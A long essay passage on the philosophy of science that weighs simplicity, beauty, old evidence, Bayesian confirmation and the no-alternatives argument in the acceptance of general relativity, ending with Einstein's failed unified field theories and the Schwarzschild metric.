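Einstein wrote of simplicity and Dirac of beauty, and they meant different things. Dirac (1939), in *The Relation between Mathematics and Physics*, thought relativity had made simplicity a poor guide. Newton's law of gravity is a very simple equation, but physicists must develop an elaborate technique before they can even write down Einstein's. He said mathematicians could argue that Einstein's law is simpler, but only by giving the word a meaning too subtle to be useful in research. He proposed that physicists aim for beauty first and consider simplicity second.

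When people call a theory elegant, they may be praising its brevity, its few adjustable constants, its few independent assumptions, its unity, its symmetry or just its pleasing form. These qualities do not always go together, as a comparison of general relativity with its two main rivals shows.

| | Newton | Nordström | Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that describe gravity | 1 | 1 | 10 |
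| Field equations | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Derivative terms in each equation, written out | 3 | 4 | up to 4,800 |
| Constants | $G$ | $G$, $c$ | $G$, $c$ |
| Geometry fixed in advance | all | most | none |

The figure of 4,800 comes from writing out one component of the Ricci tensor $R_{\mu\nu}$ in terms of the metric. Each Christoffel symbol is a sum of 12 products. The component contains 32 products of two Christoffel symbols, which give 32 × 144 = 4,608 terms. It also contains eight derivatives of Christoffel symbols, which add 8 × 24 = 192. Many of these terms cancel or combine, but the full equation is still far longer than Newton's or Nordström's.

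In tensor notation the same equation has a handful of symbols, but Feynman showed in his lectures that such brevity can mean little. He imagined moving all the terms of every law of physics to one side, so that they add up to zero, then squaring each result and adding the squares. If the total is called $U$, all of physics becomes $U=0$, which contains no information beyond the definition of $U$. The symbols in Einstein's equation are less arbitrary than $U$, because mathematicians had defined curvature long before anyone connected it with gravity.

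Einstein's theory and Nordström's are equally simple by number of adjustable constants, since neither has any beyond $G$ and $c$. Einstein's theory does better on the number of independent assumptions. Newton needed one law for how masses produce gravity and another for how bodies move under it. In general relativity, the field equations imply that energy and momentum are conserved, and for a cloud of dust it follows that every grain takes the straightest path through spacetime.

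The theory also unites gravity, inertia and geometry in a single object, the metric. But it leaves out electromagnetism and matter, which made Einstein unhappy. In 1936 he compared his equations to a building with one wing of fine marble (the curvature) and another of low-grade wood (the energy-momentum of matter).

Symmetry is harder to judge. General covariance looks like a very large symmetry, but Kretschmann pointed out that almost any theory can be written in a covariant form. In another sense, general relativity has less symmetry than special relativity, whose spacetime looks the same at every place and in every direction. Dirac said that most people considered general relativity a smaller advance in beauty than special relativity and so believed in it a little less firmly.

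He thought nobody could define mathematical beauty, just as nobody could define beauty in art, though people who study mathematics usually agree about it. But such judgements can change quickly, as Einstein's judgement of Abraham's theory did.

Nordström's theory could be stated more briefly, while Einstein's was more unified and had no fixed geometry. Anyone who says that elegance supported general relativity therefore has to say which kind of elegance they mean and why it should be a sign of truth.

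### Criteria that conflict

In a 1973 lecture, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can agree on the list and still disagree about a theory, because each quality is vague and one may conflict with another. For example, Copernicus's astronomy gave a simpler rough explanation than Ptolemy's of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but it didn't make calculating a planet's position any simpler.

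Kuhn concluded that these criteria work as values, which influence a scientist's choice without dictating it. By his account, a physicist in November 1915 could reasonably have accepted general relativity because it explained Mercury's orbit and had broad scope. Another could just as reasonably have waited, because the theory was hard to calculate with and overturned so much established physics. Both could have agreed that it deserved more work. Kuhn's account explains why reasonable people differed, but it doesn't give a doubter a reason to believe the theory.

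Norton (2012), in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, objects to calling criteria such as simplicity "values". People choose their values, and different communities may legitimately choose different ones, but a criterion for choosing theories is a means of finding the true one, and whether it works depends on the world. Consistency clearly works, since an inconsistent theory cannot be true. Nobody has given an equally short argument for simplicity, so the question is whether a longer one exists.

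### Overfitting and changes of mind

The philosopher Elliott Sober, working with Malcolm Forster, found one in statistics. A formula with enough adjustable constants can pass through every point on a graph, but it then also fits the random errors in the data and predicts new points badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. In the 1970s Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, one can estimate how well a formula will predict new data by the score

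$$\ln L - k,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the formula gives to the existing data and $k$ is the number of constants adjusted to fit them. Each extra constant has to improve the fit by more than one unit to be worth having.

Mercury's orbit can serve as an example, though the theorem needs much more data than a single number. If we treat the unexplained 45″ ± 5″ as a measurement with a standard deviation of 5″ and leave out a constant that all the theories share, the scores are as follows.

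| Theory | Extra advance per century | Constants adjusted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordström | −7″ | 0 | −54.1 |
| Newton | 0″ | 0 | −40.5 |
| *Entwurf* | 18″ | 0 | −14.6 |
| Newton with a changed exponent | 45″ | 1 | −1.0 |
| General relativity | 43″ | 0 | −0.1 |

Nordström's theory, Newton's and the *Entwurf* theory do badly because they don't fit the data. Simplicity matters only in the comparison between general relativity and Hall's adjusted version of Newton's law, and there the advantage is less than one unit. Hall's changed exponent would also have disturbed the Moon's motion, which counted more heavily against his law than simplicity did.

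Sober's argument is the most rigorous defence of simplicity, but it covers only one kind, having few adjustable constants. The score estimates how well a formula will predict more data of the same sort, such as later measurements of Mercury, but not data of a different sort, such as the bending of starlight. A formula known to be false can also have the best score. In 1915, Sober's argument would have justified using Einstein's equations to calculate orbits, but not believing that spacetime is curved.

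The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that starting with the simpler theory limits how often a physicist may have to change his mind, without claiming that simple theories are likely to be true. Suppose a law may contain an extra term of unknown size. A tiny term could stay hidden until instruments improve, so measurements can never prove that the term is absent. A physicist who starts without the term will change his mind at most once, when it shows up. One who starts with it must drop it if measurements keep finding nothing, or he will never reach the truth if the term is absent. The term may still turn up later, and he will then have to change his mind a second time.

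Kelly proved general versions of this result. He compares the rule to advice for a lost motorist. The best route to any distant city may begin with the same road to the motorway, so a local can give good directions without knowing where the motorist lives.

The cosmological constant, the $b$ term in Lovelock's theorem, illustrates Kelly's point. Einstein left it out in 1915, added it in 1917 and dropped it in 1931. Most cosmologists restored it after 1998, when observations of distant exploding stars showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. That is three changes of mind, and someone who had waited for evidence before adding the term would have needed only one.

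By Kelly's argument, physicists in 1915 should have adopted general relativity before any version with extra fields or constants, and kept it until a measurement went against it. This is a policy for research, not an estimate of the probability that the theory is true. It also conflicts with Dirac's advice, because the policy is efficient only if physicists give up the simpler theory once the evidence requires it. In 1913 Kelly's rule might well have favoured Nordström's theory, which predicted no bending of starlight, because it had one function where Einstein's had ten.

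### Background facts and trained taste

Norton thinks that when an appeal to simplicity works, it works because of some fact about the subject. In one of his examples, tide forecasters fit the record of a harbour's water level with a sum of many regular waves, although a formula with fewer constants could fit a short stretch of the record just as well. They choose waves because they know that the Moon and the Sun cause the tides, and the motions of those bodies determine the period of each wave, so a forecaster who calls the result the simplest curve is relying on astronomy.

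On this view, the question for general relativity is which facts supported Einstein's assumptions, rather than whether his equations were simple. Leaving out higher derivatives, for example, was reasonable only to the extent that there was reason to expect the new law to resemble the known ones. Conservation of energy and momentum had much stronger support. In 1915, the assumption that gravity involves the whole metric and nothing else had little support apart from the theory's success in explaining Mercury's orbit.

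Norton's account is the only one of these on which simplicity could have justified belief in general relativity in 1915, and only as far as each background fact was secure. A physicist who had already weighed those facts could not have counted simplicity as a further reason to believe the theory.

McAllister left open how anyone could justify trusting beauty. One way would be to give a general reason to think that the world has a beautiful structure. Another would be to check whether beautiful theories in the history of science had tended to be closer to the truth. He found that Dirac had not worked out either justification.

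In his 1996 book *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, McAllister developed the historical option into an account of taste. He argued that scientists come to find a feature beautiful because successful theories have had it, and that they value it more as they see more success, a process he calls the aesthetic induction. If taste forms this way, it provides some evidence of truth, as the common features of known laws do, but it adjusts slowly to new kinds of theory. When one succeeds, scientists may find it ugly at first and learn to like it later.

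Einstein mistrusted mathematical elegance until it seemed to have worked for him, then trusted it for the rest of his life. Dirac also had successes to support his taste for mathematical beauty, because the Lorentz transformations, which relate observers in uniform motion in special relativity, had led him to his equation for the electron and to antimatter.

On McAllister's account, beauty gave physicists little reason to believe general relativity in 1915. They had formed their taste on Newton and Maxwell, whose theories have a fixed spacetime, and Max von Laue still published a long and sympathetic review of Nordström's theory in 1917. McAllister sees more continuity, and thinks relativity suited the taste of classical physicists much better than quantum theory did. Either way, no earlier theory with curved spacetime had succeeded, so past success could not have given anyone in 1915 a taste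 for it. Dirac praised the theory's beauty in 1980, after six decades of successful tests. If McAllister is right about how taste forms, those tests had helped to make the theory look beautiful, so Dirac could not count its beauty as a separate reason to believe it.

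## Confirmation from known facts and from missing rivals

In November 1915 the best observational support for general relativity was an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. The usual rule for weighing evidence gives a known fact no weight, so philosophers have found it hard to say why explaining the orbit counted in the theory's favour, though it seems obvious that it did. Some of them also argue that a theory gains support when scientists look hard for a rival and find none, but an argument of this kind misled Einstein in 1913.

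### Why a known fact seems to count for nothing

Scientists often argue for new theories from old facts. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, notes that Copernicus used observations made over thousands of years and that Newton argued for his law of gravity from results Kepler had already established. Einstein argued for general relativity from an already known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Glymour thinks that without this argument the British would probably not have mounted their eclipse expeditions in 1919.

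Bayes's rule seems to rule such arguments out. Let $H$ be the theory and $E$ the old evidence. Someone who is certain of $E$ gives it probability 1, and also gives it probability 1 on the assumption that $H$ is true. Therefore

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}=\frac{1\times P(H)}{1}=P(H).$$

The theory is exactly as probable as before. Nobody is completely certain of a measurement, but allowing for that barely helps. If a physicist was 99 per cent sure of Mercury's excess motion and gave a 20 per cent chance to a theory that implied it, the rule would raise that chance to only 20.2 per cent.

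The philosopher Ellery Eells divided the problem in two, as Sprenger (2015) explains in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*. One task is to say why Einstein's confidence rose in the week he did the calculation. The other is to say why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for a student who learned about the orbit and the theory years ago and is already certain of the calculation.

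### Learning what a theory implies

Einstein had long known Mercury's orbit, but he did not know that his new equations implied it until he did the calculation. Garber proposed in 1983 that this discovery, rather than the orbit itself, raised the probability of the theory. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent such a discovery because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of every theory. Garber dropped this assumption and proved that a person can consistently be unsure whether the theory $H$ implies the evidence $E$, and that learning that it does can make $H$ more probable even when $E$ is already certain.

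He did not say when this would happen. Richard Jeffrey added the condition that a theory becomes no less probable when we learn that it makes a definite prediction about the fact, whether right or wrong. Sprenger objects that definite predictions make a theory more worth testing, not more likely to be true.

Jeffrey also considered a simpler assumption, that the physicist is sure from the start that the theory will give some definite result. Suppose such a physicist gives general relativity a 20 per cent chance, and thinks that a wrong theory has one chance in twenty of giving Mercury's figure by accident. If the theory is right and nothing else disturbs the orbit, it has to give that figure. Learning that it does so raises its probability to

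$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.05}=83\%.$$

The philosopher John Earman doubted that Einstein was in this position. Einstein admitted in the Mercury paper that he hadn't proved his solution for the Sun's field was the only one, so even after the calculation it wasn't quite certain what the theory implied.

Glymour had already discussed this kind of answer and thought it correct "in a sense". But he did not think logical implication was the relation that mattered, because a theory can imply a fact trivially, for instance when someone has added the fact to it as an extra assumption. He wanted philosophers to describe the closer connection that scientists recognise when they call a fact relevant to a theory.

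Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach. It is a mathematical truth that $H$ implies $E$, and he finds it bizarre that mathematics alone should confirm a theory of gravity. Discovering that $H$ implies $E$ may have raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug might also have done that without being evidence. Howson points out that Einstein, in his paper, named the motion of Mercury as the important confirmation.

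### Setting the known fact aside

Another answer is to use the probability that the fact would have had for someone who did not know it. For example, anyone judging whether a coin is fair after three tosses uses the probability that the result had before the tosses, not its present probability of 1.

Glymour argued that Mercury is a harder case, because there was no single moment at which astronomers learned of the anomaly. Le Verrier calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890. Both men had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. In 1912 Eric Doolittle obtained almost the same value as Newcomb by a method that did not assume convergence. Belief in the anomaly therefore grew gradually, and it is unclear which stage a physicist of 1915 should have gone back to.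 Removing the anomaly from someone's beliefs also means removing everything that implies it, and there is no obvious rule for how far to go.

Howson defended a version of this answer in the 1980s. By 2017 he preferred to leave out personal beliefs and ask what probability each theory alone gives to the observed motion. General relativity makes it practically certain, while Newton's theory makes it extremely improbable. If the margin in the observed 45″ ± 5″ is a standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, the ratio of the two probabilities is more than $10^{17}$ to 1. Howson concludes that Mercury's motion strongly confirmed general relativity for anyone who had initially given the theory more than a negligible chance.

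That ratio applies only to Newton's theory without unseen matter near the Sun. If a physicist thought there was one chance in twenty that such matter would produce the right excess, the ratio would be 20 to 1, and a theory that started with a probability of 20 per cent would rise to 83 per cent. Garber's approach gave the same result above, so he and Howson can agree on how much support the theory gained even though they disagree about what supported it.

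Howson also relies on the claim that practically all physicists, then and now, have regarded Mercury as powerful evidence. British physicists before 1919 are an awkward case for this claim. Earman and Glymour found that they knew Einstein had explained Mercury's motion and were still not inclined to accept his theory. Apart from de Sitter's papers, no article in a British scientific journal applied or extended the theory. These physicists may have agreed that Mercury was good evidence but started with a much lower opinion of the theory. If the evidence favours a theory by a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, a theory that starts with a probability of 1 per cent rises to only 17 per cent.

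Sprenger combines the two approaches. Like Garber, he holds that the scientist learns that $H$ accounts for $E$. Like Howson in the 1980s, he measures the effect with hypothetical probabilities, those of a scientist who understands the theories but lacks full knowledge of past observations. He needs three conditions:

1. If $H$ is true and implies $E$, then $E$ is certain.
2. If $H$ is false, learning that it implies $E$ does not change the probability of $E$. Sprenger's example is a man who has had to cancel a ski trip and mentions that he would have bought a new jacket for it. His remark doesn't affect the chance that he will buy one anyway.
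3. If $H$ is true but does not account for $E$, then $E$ is not too probable. The exact limit depends on how strongly the truth of $H$ bears on whether it accounts for $E$.

He proves from these that the discovery raises the probability of $H$. The increase is larger when the discovery is more surprising, and zero when someone has designed the theory to give the known result. Einstein's discovery was surprising in this sense because he had no constant he could adjust to give the right figure.

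Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger’s “A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence”*, objects that because Einstein already knew the figure for Mercury's precession, the beliefs of an imaginary scientist who does not know it cannot explain why Einstein's own confidence rose. This is a fair objection to using such beliefs to explain Einstein's reaction in the week of the calculation, but a weaker one to using them to explain why Mercury's precession is still evidence for the theory today.

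### Comparing the theory with its rivals

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, broadened what a scientist can learn about how a theory relates to a known fact. The theory has to explain the fact adequately but need not imply it, and it also matters whether the best rival explains it. They assume that the theory is more probable if it alone explains the fact than if only the rival does or neither does. They also assume that if both explain the fact, the theory is more probable than if only the rival does, and at least as probable as if neither does. It follows that learning that the theory explains the fact makes the theory more probable. November 1915 looks like the most favourable case, because Einstein's theory gave the right figure and Nordström's did not.

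Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, found a gap in this proposal. Its assumptions allow someone to give a theory a probability of 90 per cent if it and its rival both explain the fact, but only 50 per cent if it alone does. A person who expected both to explain the fact would then lose confidence in the theory on learning that its rival had failed, which makes no sense.

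Eva and Hartmann suggest that scientists care mainly about the proposition $A$ that the theory is the only available one that accounts for the fact. If the theory is more probable when $A$ is true than when $A$ is false, growing more confident of $A$ raises the theory's probability. For example, a physicist might give general relativity an 80 per cent chance if it alone explains Mercury's orbit and 10 per cent otherwise. If the calculation raised the physicist's confidence in $A$ from 20 to 80 per cent, the probability of the theory would rise from 24 to 66 per cent.

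This fits the history well, but it depends on which explanations counted as available. Le Verrier had proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, and the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger a ring of matter around the Sun. Eva and Hartmann say that neither was a serious competitor by 1915. Einstein did not take that for granted, and in the Mercury paper he cited a recent article by Freundlich, who had argued that Newtonian theory could not satisfactorily explain the anomalies with such matter. A physicist who rejected Freundlich's argument had less reason to accept $A$.

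### Prediction and accommodation

Howson's calculation gives the same result whether the fact or the theory came first. Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* describes the usual Bayesian practice as pretending that all the hypotheses had been there from the start. Many scientists nevertheless give a theory extra credit for predicting something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* calls this view predictivism and defines it as the claim that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to accommodate it.

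The physicist Steven Weinberg traced the preference for predictions over explanations of known facts to distrust of theorists, who may adjust a theory until it fits what they already know. In a passage that the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, he added that predictions made in advance also have a weakness, because the experimenter knows what answer the theory requires. The astronomers of 1919 knew what general relativity predicted when they decided which plates to trust. Newcomb had calculated Mercury's motion long before the theory existed, so he could not have favoured it even unconsciously.

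In the 1970s the philosophers Elie Zahar and John Worrall argued that a fact's novelty does not depend on when it was discovered. Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Worrall asked whether the theorist had used the fact to construct the theory, for example by choosing a constant to match it. A fact used in this way cannot support the theory's central idea, because the theorist could have matched a different value just as easily.

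Mercury's orbit counts fully as evidence for general relativity under Worrall's test, because Einstein had no constant left to adjust to fit it. The case is less clear under Zahar's wording. Howson says that Einstein did not use Mercury in constructing the theory. That is true of the equations, but Einstein had long wanted to explain the anomaly, and he counted the *Entwurf* theory's wrong figure for it against that theory. This would matter if he had gone through many theories and kept the first one that fitted. If each wrong theory had a one in twenty chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one match among twenty would be 64 per cent. Einstein had calculated the orbit for only two theories, which lowers the chance to about 10 per cent.

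In 1984 Howson gave an example of real accommodation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*. Newton's theory can also account for Mercury if the Sun is flattened at the poles, but the physicist has to choose the amount of flattening that gives the right orbit. Suppose twenty amounts are equally likely and only one works. The version with that amount fits perfectly but starts with one twentieth of the probability of the flattening hypothesis as a whole. On this account, accommodation counts for less because adjustable theories spread their probability over many possible results, and the timing of the evidence is irrelevant.

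Mayo goes further, holding that novelty matters only when it makes a test severe, meaning that a false theory would probably have failed it. *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* defends a weaker rule, that scientists should prefer novel data unless they have a reason not to. It uses this rule to revive some of Earman and Glymour's doubts about the eclipse measurements.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, the historian of physics Stephen Brush reported that the bending of starlight won the theory favourable publicity, but that most scientists gave it no more weight than Mercury's orbit. A new fact could even count for less at first, because nobody had had time to look for other explanations, whereas astronomers had been trying to explain Mercury's orbit for decades. In a later article, *Why Was Relativity Accepted?*, Brush noted that historians had studied the origins of physical theories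 much more closely than how those theories become established knowledge.

The British change of mind after the 1919 eclipse need not contradict him, because the eclipse did more than confirm a prediction made in advance. It also counted against the idea that a ring of matter explained Mercury's orbit, which the orbit alone could not rule out. A ring heavy enough to explain the orbit would still be much too light to bend starlight by 1.75″. The measurement would have counted against the ring even if someone had made it in 1900.

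### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, consider theories that scientists cannot yet test, such as string theory. They ask whether a long and unsuccessful search for alternatives is itself a reason to trust such a theory. Their model has four variables:

- $T$: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
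- $F_A$: scientists have looked for an alternative and have not found one.
- $Y$: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical requirements and fit the same data, but make different predictions.
- $D$: the difficulty of finding an alternative, given the scientists' ability and tools.

Dawid and colleagues argue that a failed search for alternatives to a theory suggests that few exist, and that a theory with few alternatives is more likely to be adequate. They make five assumptions.

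1. For someone who already knew how many alternatives exist, the failed search would say nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
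5. For at least two possible values of $Y$, the smaller one makes both failure and adequacy strictly more likely.

They prove that in this case $P(T\mid F_A)>P(T)$. The proof comes down to the identity

$$P(T,F_A)-P(T)P(F_A)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k} d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj}).$$

Here $y_k$ is the probability that there are $k$ alternatives, and $d_j$ is the probability of difficulty $j$. If there are $k$ alternatives, $t_k$ is the probability that the theory is adequate, and $f_{kj}$ is the probability that the search fails at difficulty $j$. The third and fourth assumptions imply that the two brackets never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. The fifth implies that at least one term is positive. The result also holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

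The theorem does not establish how large the increase is, and a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard. Suppose there are either no alternatives or nine, with equal probability. The theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10 per cent chance if there are nine. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are nine alternatives, scientists have a 20 per cent chance of missing all of them when the problem is easy and a 90 per cent chance when it is hard.

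| What the scientists know about the problem | Adequate before the search | Adequate after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is easy | 50% | 77% |
| Nothing | 50% | 62% |
| It is hard | 50% | 52% |

In the middle row, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 61 per cent, so the scientists learn roughly as much about their own limits as about the theory.

Dawid and colleagues suggest using a field's history to judge how strongly a failed search for alternatives supports a theory. If similar theories have repeatedly passed their tests, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may be true of the next one. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the argument has a significant effect only with implausible initial probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives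 Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the required probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field.

The second assumption, that difficulty and number are independent, is less important than it seems, because *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem that does not require it.

### The argument in 1913

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann believed that only the *Entwurf* equations met their requirements. The no-alternatives argument would have given these equations little support. Hardly anyone was searching for alternatives, the mathematics was new to physicists, and the problem was clearly hard, so the last row of the table fits best. The field also had a poor record, since Einstein had dropped his first attempt of 1907 and changed the field equation of his 1912 theory within about a month.

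Einstein's search had turned up two better candidates, which he wrote down in his notebook and rejected for bad reasons. The model depends on scientists recognising an alternative when they find one, but a mistaken test can lead them to reject a good one. Nordström's theory was also available, and Einstein could rule it out as an alternative only by insisting that gravity needs all ten components of the metric. A theorist can always reduce the number of rivals by adding requirements, but then the requirements need support.

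Dawid and colleagues note that scientists often make such arguments for general principles and leave the details open. From the 1980s, particle physicists were convinced that only something like the Higgs mechanism could explain their data, but they didn't trust any particular version of it. Einstein's 1913 argument holds up better when read this way, because his general approach, in which matter acts on the whole metric, survived and only the particular equations were wrong.

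Einstein wrongly thought in 1914 that he had a proof of uniqueness. A valid proof would have been far stronger than a failed search for alternatives, because it would also have covered those nobody had thought of.

### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists are generally bad at thinking of all the theories that could explain their evidence. They have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew of when the evidence supported another theory equally well, one that nobody had yet conceived and that later scientists adopted. From this record, he concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived rivals too. His argument is directed at eliminative reasoning, the method that Norton attributes to Einstein, because ruling out a theory's known rivals does not show that it is true if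 the true theory was never considered.

General relativity is a good example of such an alternative. For two centuries, all the evidence that convinced physicists of Newton's theory fitted Einstein's equally well. But Einstein's theory had unconceived alternatives of its own. One was Brans and Dicke's theory, which has an extra field and an adjustable constant. If the constant is 10, the theory predicts that Mercury's perihelion advances by about 41″ per century, well within the margin of error in 1915. Nothing Einstein knew could have ruled this theory out, although he might have objected to the extra field. Later measurements, above all the Cassini experiment, require the constant to be so large that the theory's predictions in the solar system are almost the same as Einstein's.

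Dawid and colleagues accept that unconceived alternatives may exist but think that evidence can reduce the number we should expect. If there were very many, the one theory that scientists happened to find would be unlikely to keep passing tests. The eclipse result, for example, made it less likely that general relativity was just one of many theories that fitted Mercury's orbit, though it could not exclude similar theories like Brans and Dicke's.

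The physicist Carlo Rovelli criticised Dawid's programme in *The Dangers of Non-empirical Confirmation* (2016). He agrees that theorists need such arguments to decide what to work on. But he thinks that calling them confirmation blurs the difference between a promising theory and an established one, and that relying on them too heavily makes science less reliable. His example is string theory. Rovelli works on a competing approach to quantum gravity, so he also has reason to doubt that string theory lacks alternatives.

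Dawid answers that he uses "confirmation" in the Bayesian sense, in which evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, and that such arguments do not replace experiments. By that definition, a rise from 50 to 52 per cent is confirmation. The definition is consistent, but Rovelli worries about what people do with such arguments, and Einstein's case supports that worry. In March 1914 Einstein wrote that he no longer had the slightest doubt about the *Entwurf* theory, although the lack of alternatives could at best have made it a little more probable.

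## How often elegance has led physicists right

Hanson's suggestion that Einstein was lucky is hard to judge from general relativity alone. A fairer test would count every idea that he and other physicists believed because it looked right to them, including the ideas that failed. Einstein's career is the natural place to start, because historians have documented his failures as well as his successes.

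Einstein had at least three clear successes reasoning from principle: special relativity in 1905, the gravitational redshift in 1907 and general relativity in 1915. The physicist Lee Smolin adds light quanta and the theory of Brownian motion, the jitter of small grains in a liquid, though Einstein had more data to work from in those two cases.

In *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, Smolin (2015) points out that most of what the theory is now famous for, such as black holes and the expanding universe, was unknown in 1915. The theory's later success with these phenomena is strong evidence that it is right, but it would have passed the same tests if Einstein had reached it by a lucky guess.

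### Thirty years of unified field theories

From the early 1920s until his death in April 1955, Einstein worked on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He wanted the theory to be deterministic, and he wanted its equations to have solutions that stay finite everywhere and behave like electrons and protons.

| Approach | Years | Why it appealed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dimensions | on and off, 1922–43 | Einstein's equations in five dimensions contain both his theory of gravity and Maxwell's equations | It had no particle solutions of the kind he wanted |
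| Affine theory | 1923 | It starts from a rule for carrying directions from place to place and derives the metric from it | It did not explain the electron |
| Asymmetric metric | 1925 and 1945–55 | The metric gains six components, as many as the electromagnetic field has | Charged particles in it seemed not to feel electric forces; he was still working on it when he died |
| Distant parallelism | 1928–31 | It also has six components to spare | He could not find a unique set of field equations |
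| Semivectors | 1932–34 | They seemed to be the simplest fields after vectors | They turned out to be familiar quantities in disguise |

The affine theory shows how Einstein worked. In January 1923 he was returning from Japan by steamer and thinking about a proposal by Eddington. Sauer (2019), in *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory*, follows the episode through Einstein's travel diary. On 9 January Einstein noted a new idea and wrote a paper. Four days later he wrote that he had "discovered fly in my electricity ointment". He filled 20 pages with calculations, believed he had solved the problem, and posted a revised paper from Suez. Sauer says this pattern recurred many times in later years.

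The mathematician Theodor Kaluza proposed the five-dimensional theory. Its main difficulty was explaining why nobody notices the fifth dimension. Einstein complained to Ehrenfest that it was odd to add a dimension and then artificially restrict it to keep it hidden. According to Smolin, if the fifth dimension could change shape, as space does in general relativity, the electric charges of particles would drift over time, which they do not.

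For distant parallelism, Einstein placed four mutually perpendicular vectors at every event. Each has four components, $h_{a\mu}$, which makes 16 numbers. They determine the metric:

$$g_{\mu\nu}=\sum_{a}\epsilon_a\,h_{a\mu}h_{a\nu},$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is $+1$ for the time direction and $-1$ for the three directions of space. The metric uses up ten of the 16 numbers, because turning all four vectors together at an event leaves it unchanged. Einstein hoped that the other six would describe electromagnetism. The vectors also make it possible to compare directions in distant places. Two arrows are parallel if they have the same components relative to their local vectors.

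Einstein had this idea while confined to bed with heart trouble. In May 1928 he told Zangger that he had laid "a wonderful egg", but that only the gods knew whether the bird would live long. In December 1929 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli offered to bet that Einstein would give up the theory within a year. Einstein published his last paper on it in the spring of 1931.

### Whether he was repeating what worked in 1915

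In a 1954 letter to the physicist Louis de Broglie, Einstein wrote that the equations of general relativity could *only* have been found by trusting in the greatest possible logical simplicity, and that this had made him a "fanatic believer" in the method. Van Dongen (2020), in *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist*, doubts that Einstein remembered this accurately. Einstein had needed both mathematics and physics in 1915, and in 1918 he told Besso that a trustworthy theory must be built on generalizable facts. By 1949 he wrote that no collection of facts could lead to such a theory. Van Dongen thinks Einstein changed the story at least partly to justify his later research and win others over to it.

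Einstein's method changed less than his description of it. Sauer, in *Field equations in teleparallel spacetime*, finds "striking similarities" between distant parallelism and the *Entwurf* theory. In both cases, Einstein started with a promising new mathematical object, the metric in 1912 and the four vectors in 1928, and then had to find field equations for it. In 1928 he first derived them from a Lagrangian. He later looked for equations linked by mathematical identities, but he could not show that any one set was correct. He spent about three years on each theory.

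Einstein had less guidance from known facts in seeking a unified theory than in developing general relativity. Distant parallelism reproduced Maxwell's equations and his own theory of gravity for weak fields, but other unified theories could do the same. Electricity also had no known counterpart to Galileo's law that all bodies fall at the same rate, because charged bodies do not all move alike. A proton and an electron have equal and opposite charges, but the proton is about 1,836 times heavier, so the same electric field accelerates it far less.

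Elegance also didn't narrow the choice much. Smolin knows of at least four ways to unify gravity and electromagnetism mathematically. In his earlier Logos essay, *Einstein's Legacy*, he calls unified theories "a dime a dozen" and cites estimates from string theory of more than $10^{100}$ of them.

Einstein took up these theories for their elegance, but he kept testing them against a physical requirement, that their equations have solutions representing particles. Van Dongen describes him greeting each new set of equations as having great logical simplicity, then dropping it when those solutions failed to appear.

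In the model that gave Einstein a 50 per cent chance of being skilled after two successes, five failures would reduce that chance to about 4 per cent. But the model assumes that a skilled theorist could have succeeded. Physicists later discovered two more forces, which act inside atomic nuclei, and found no way to derive quantum theory from the kind of field Einstein had in mind. If none of the theories within his reach was right, even the most skilled theorist would have failed. His failures would then be stronger evidence that he chose the wrong problem than that he lacked skill.

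### When his sense of what was reasonable misled him

Einstein also made mistakes about general relativity after he had the right equations. The best known concerns the spacetime around a star, which Karl Schwarzschild worked out within weeks of the final paper. Leaving out the terms for angles, it is

$$ds^2=\left(1-\frac{A}{r}\right)c^2dt^2-\frac{dr^2}{1-A/r},\qquad A=\frac{2GM}{c^2}.$$

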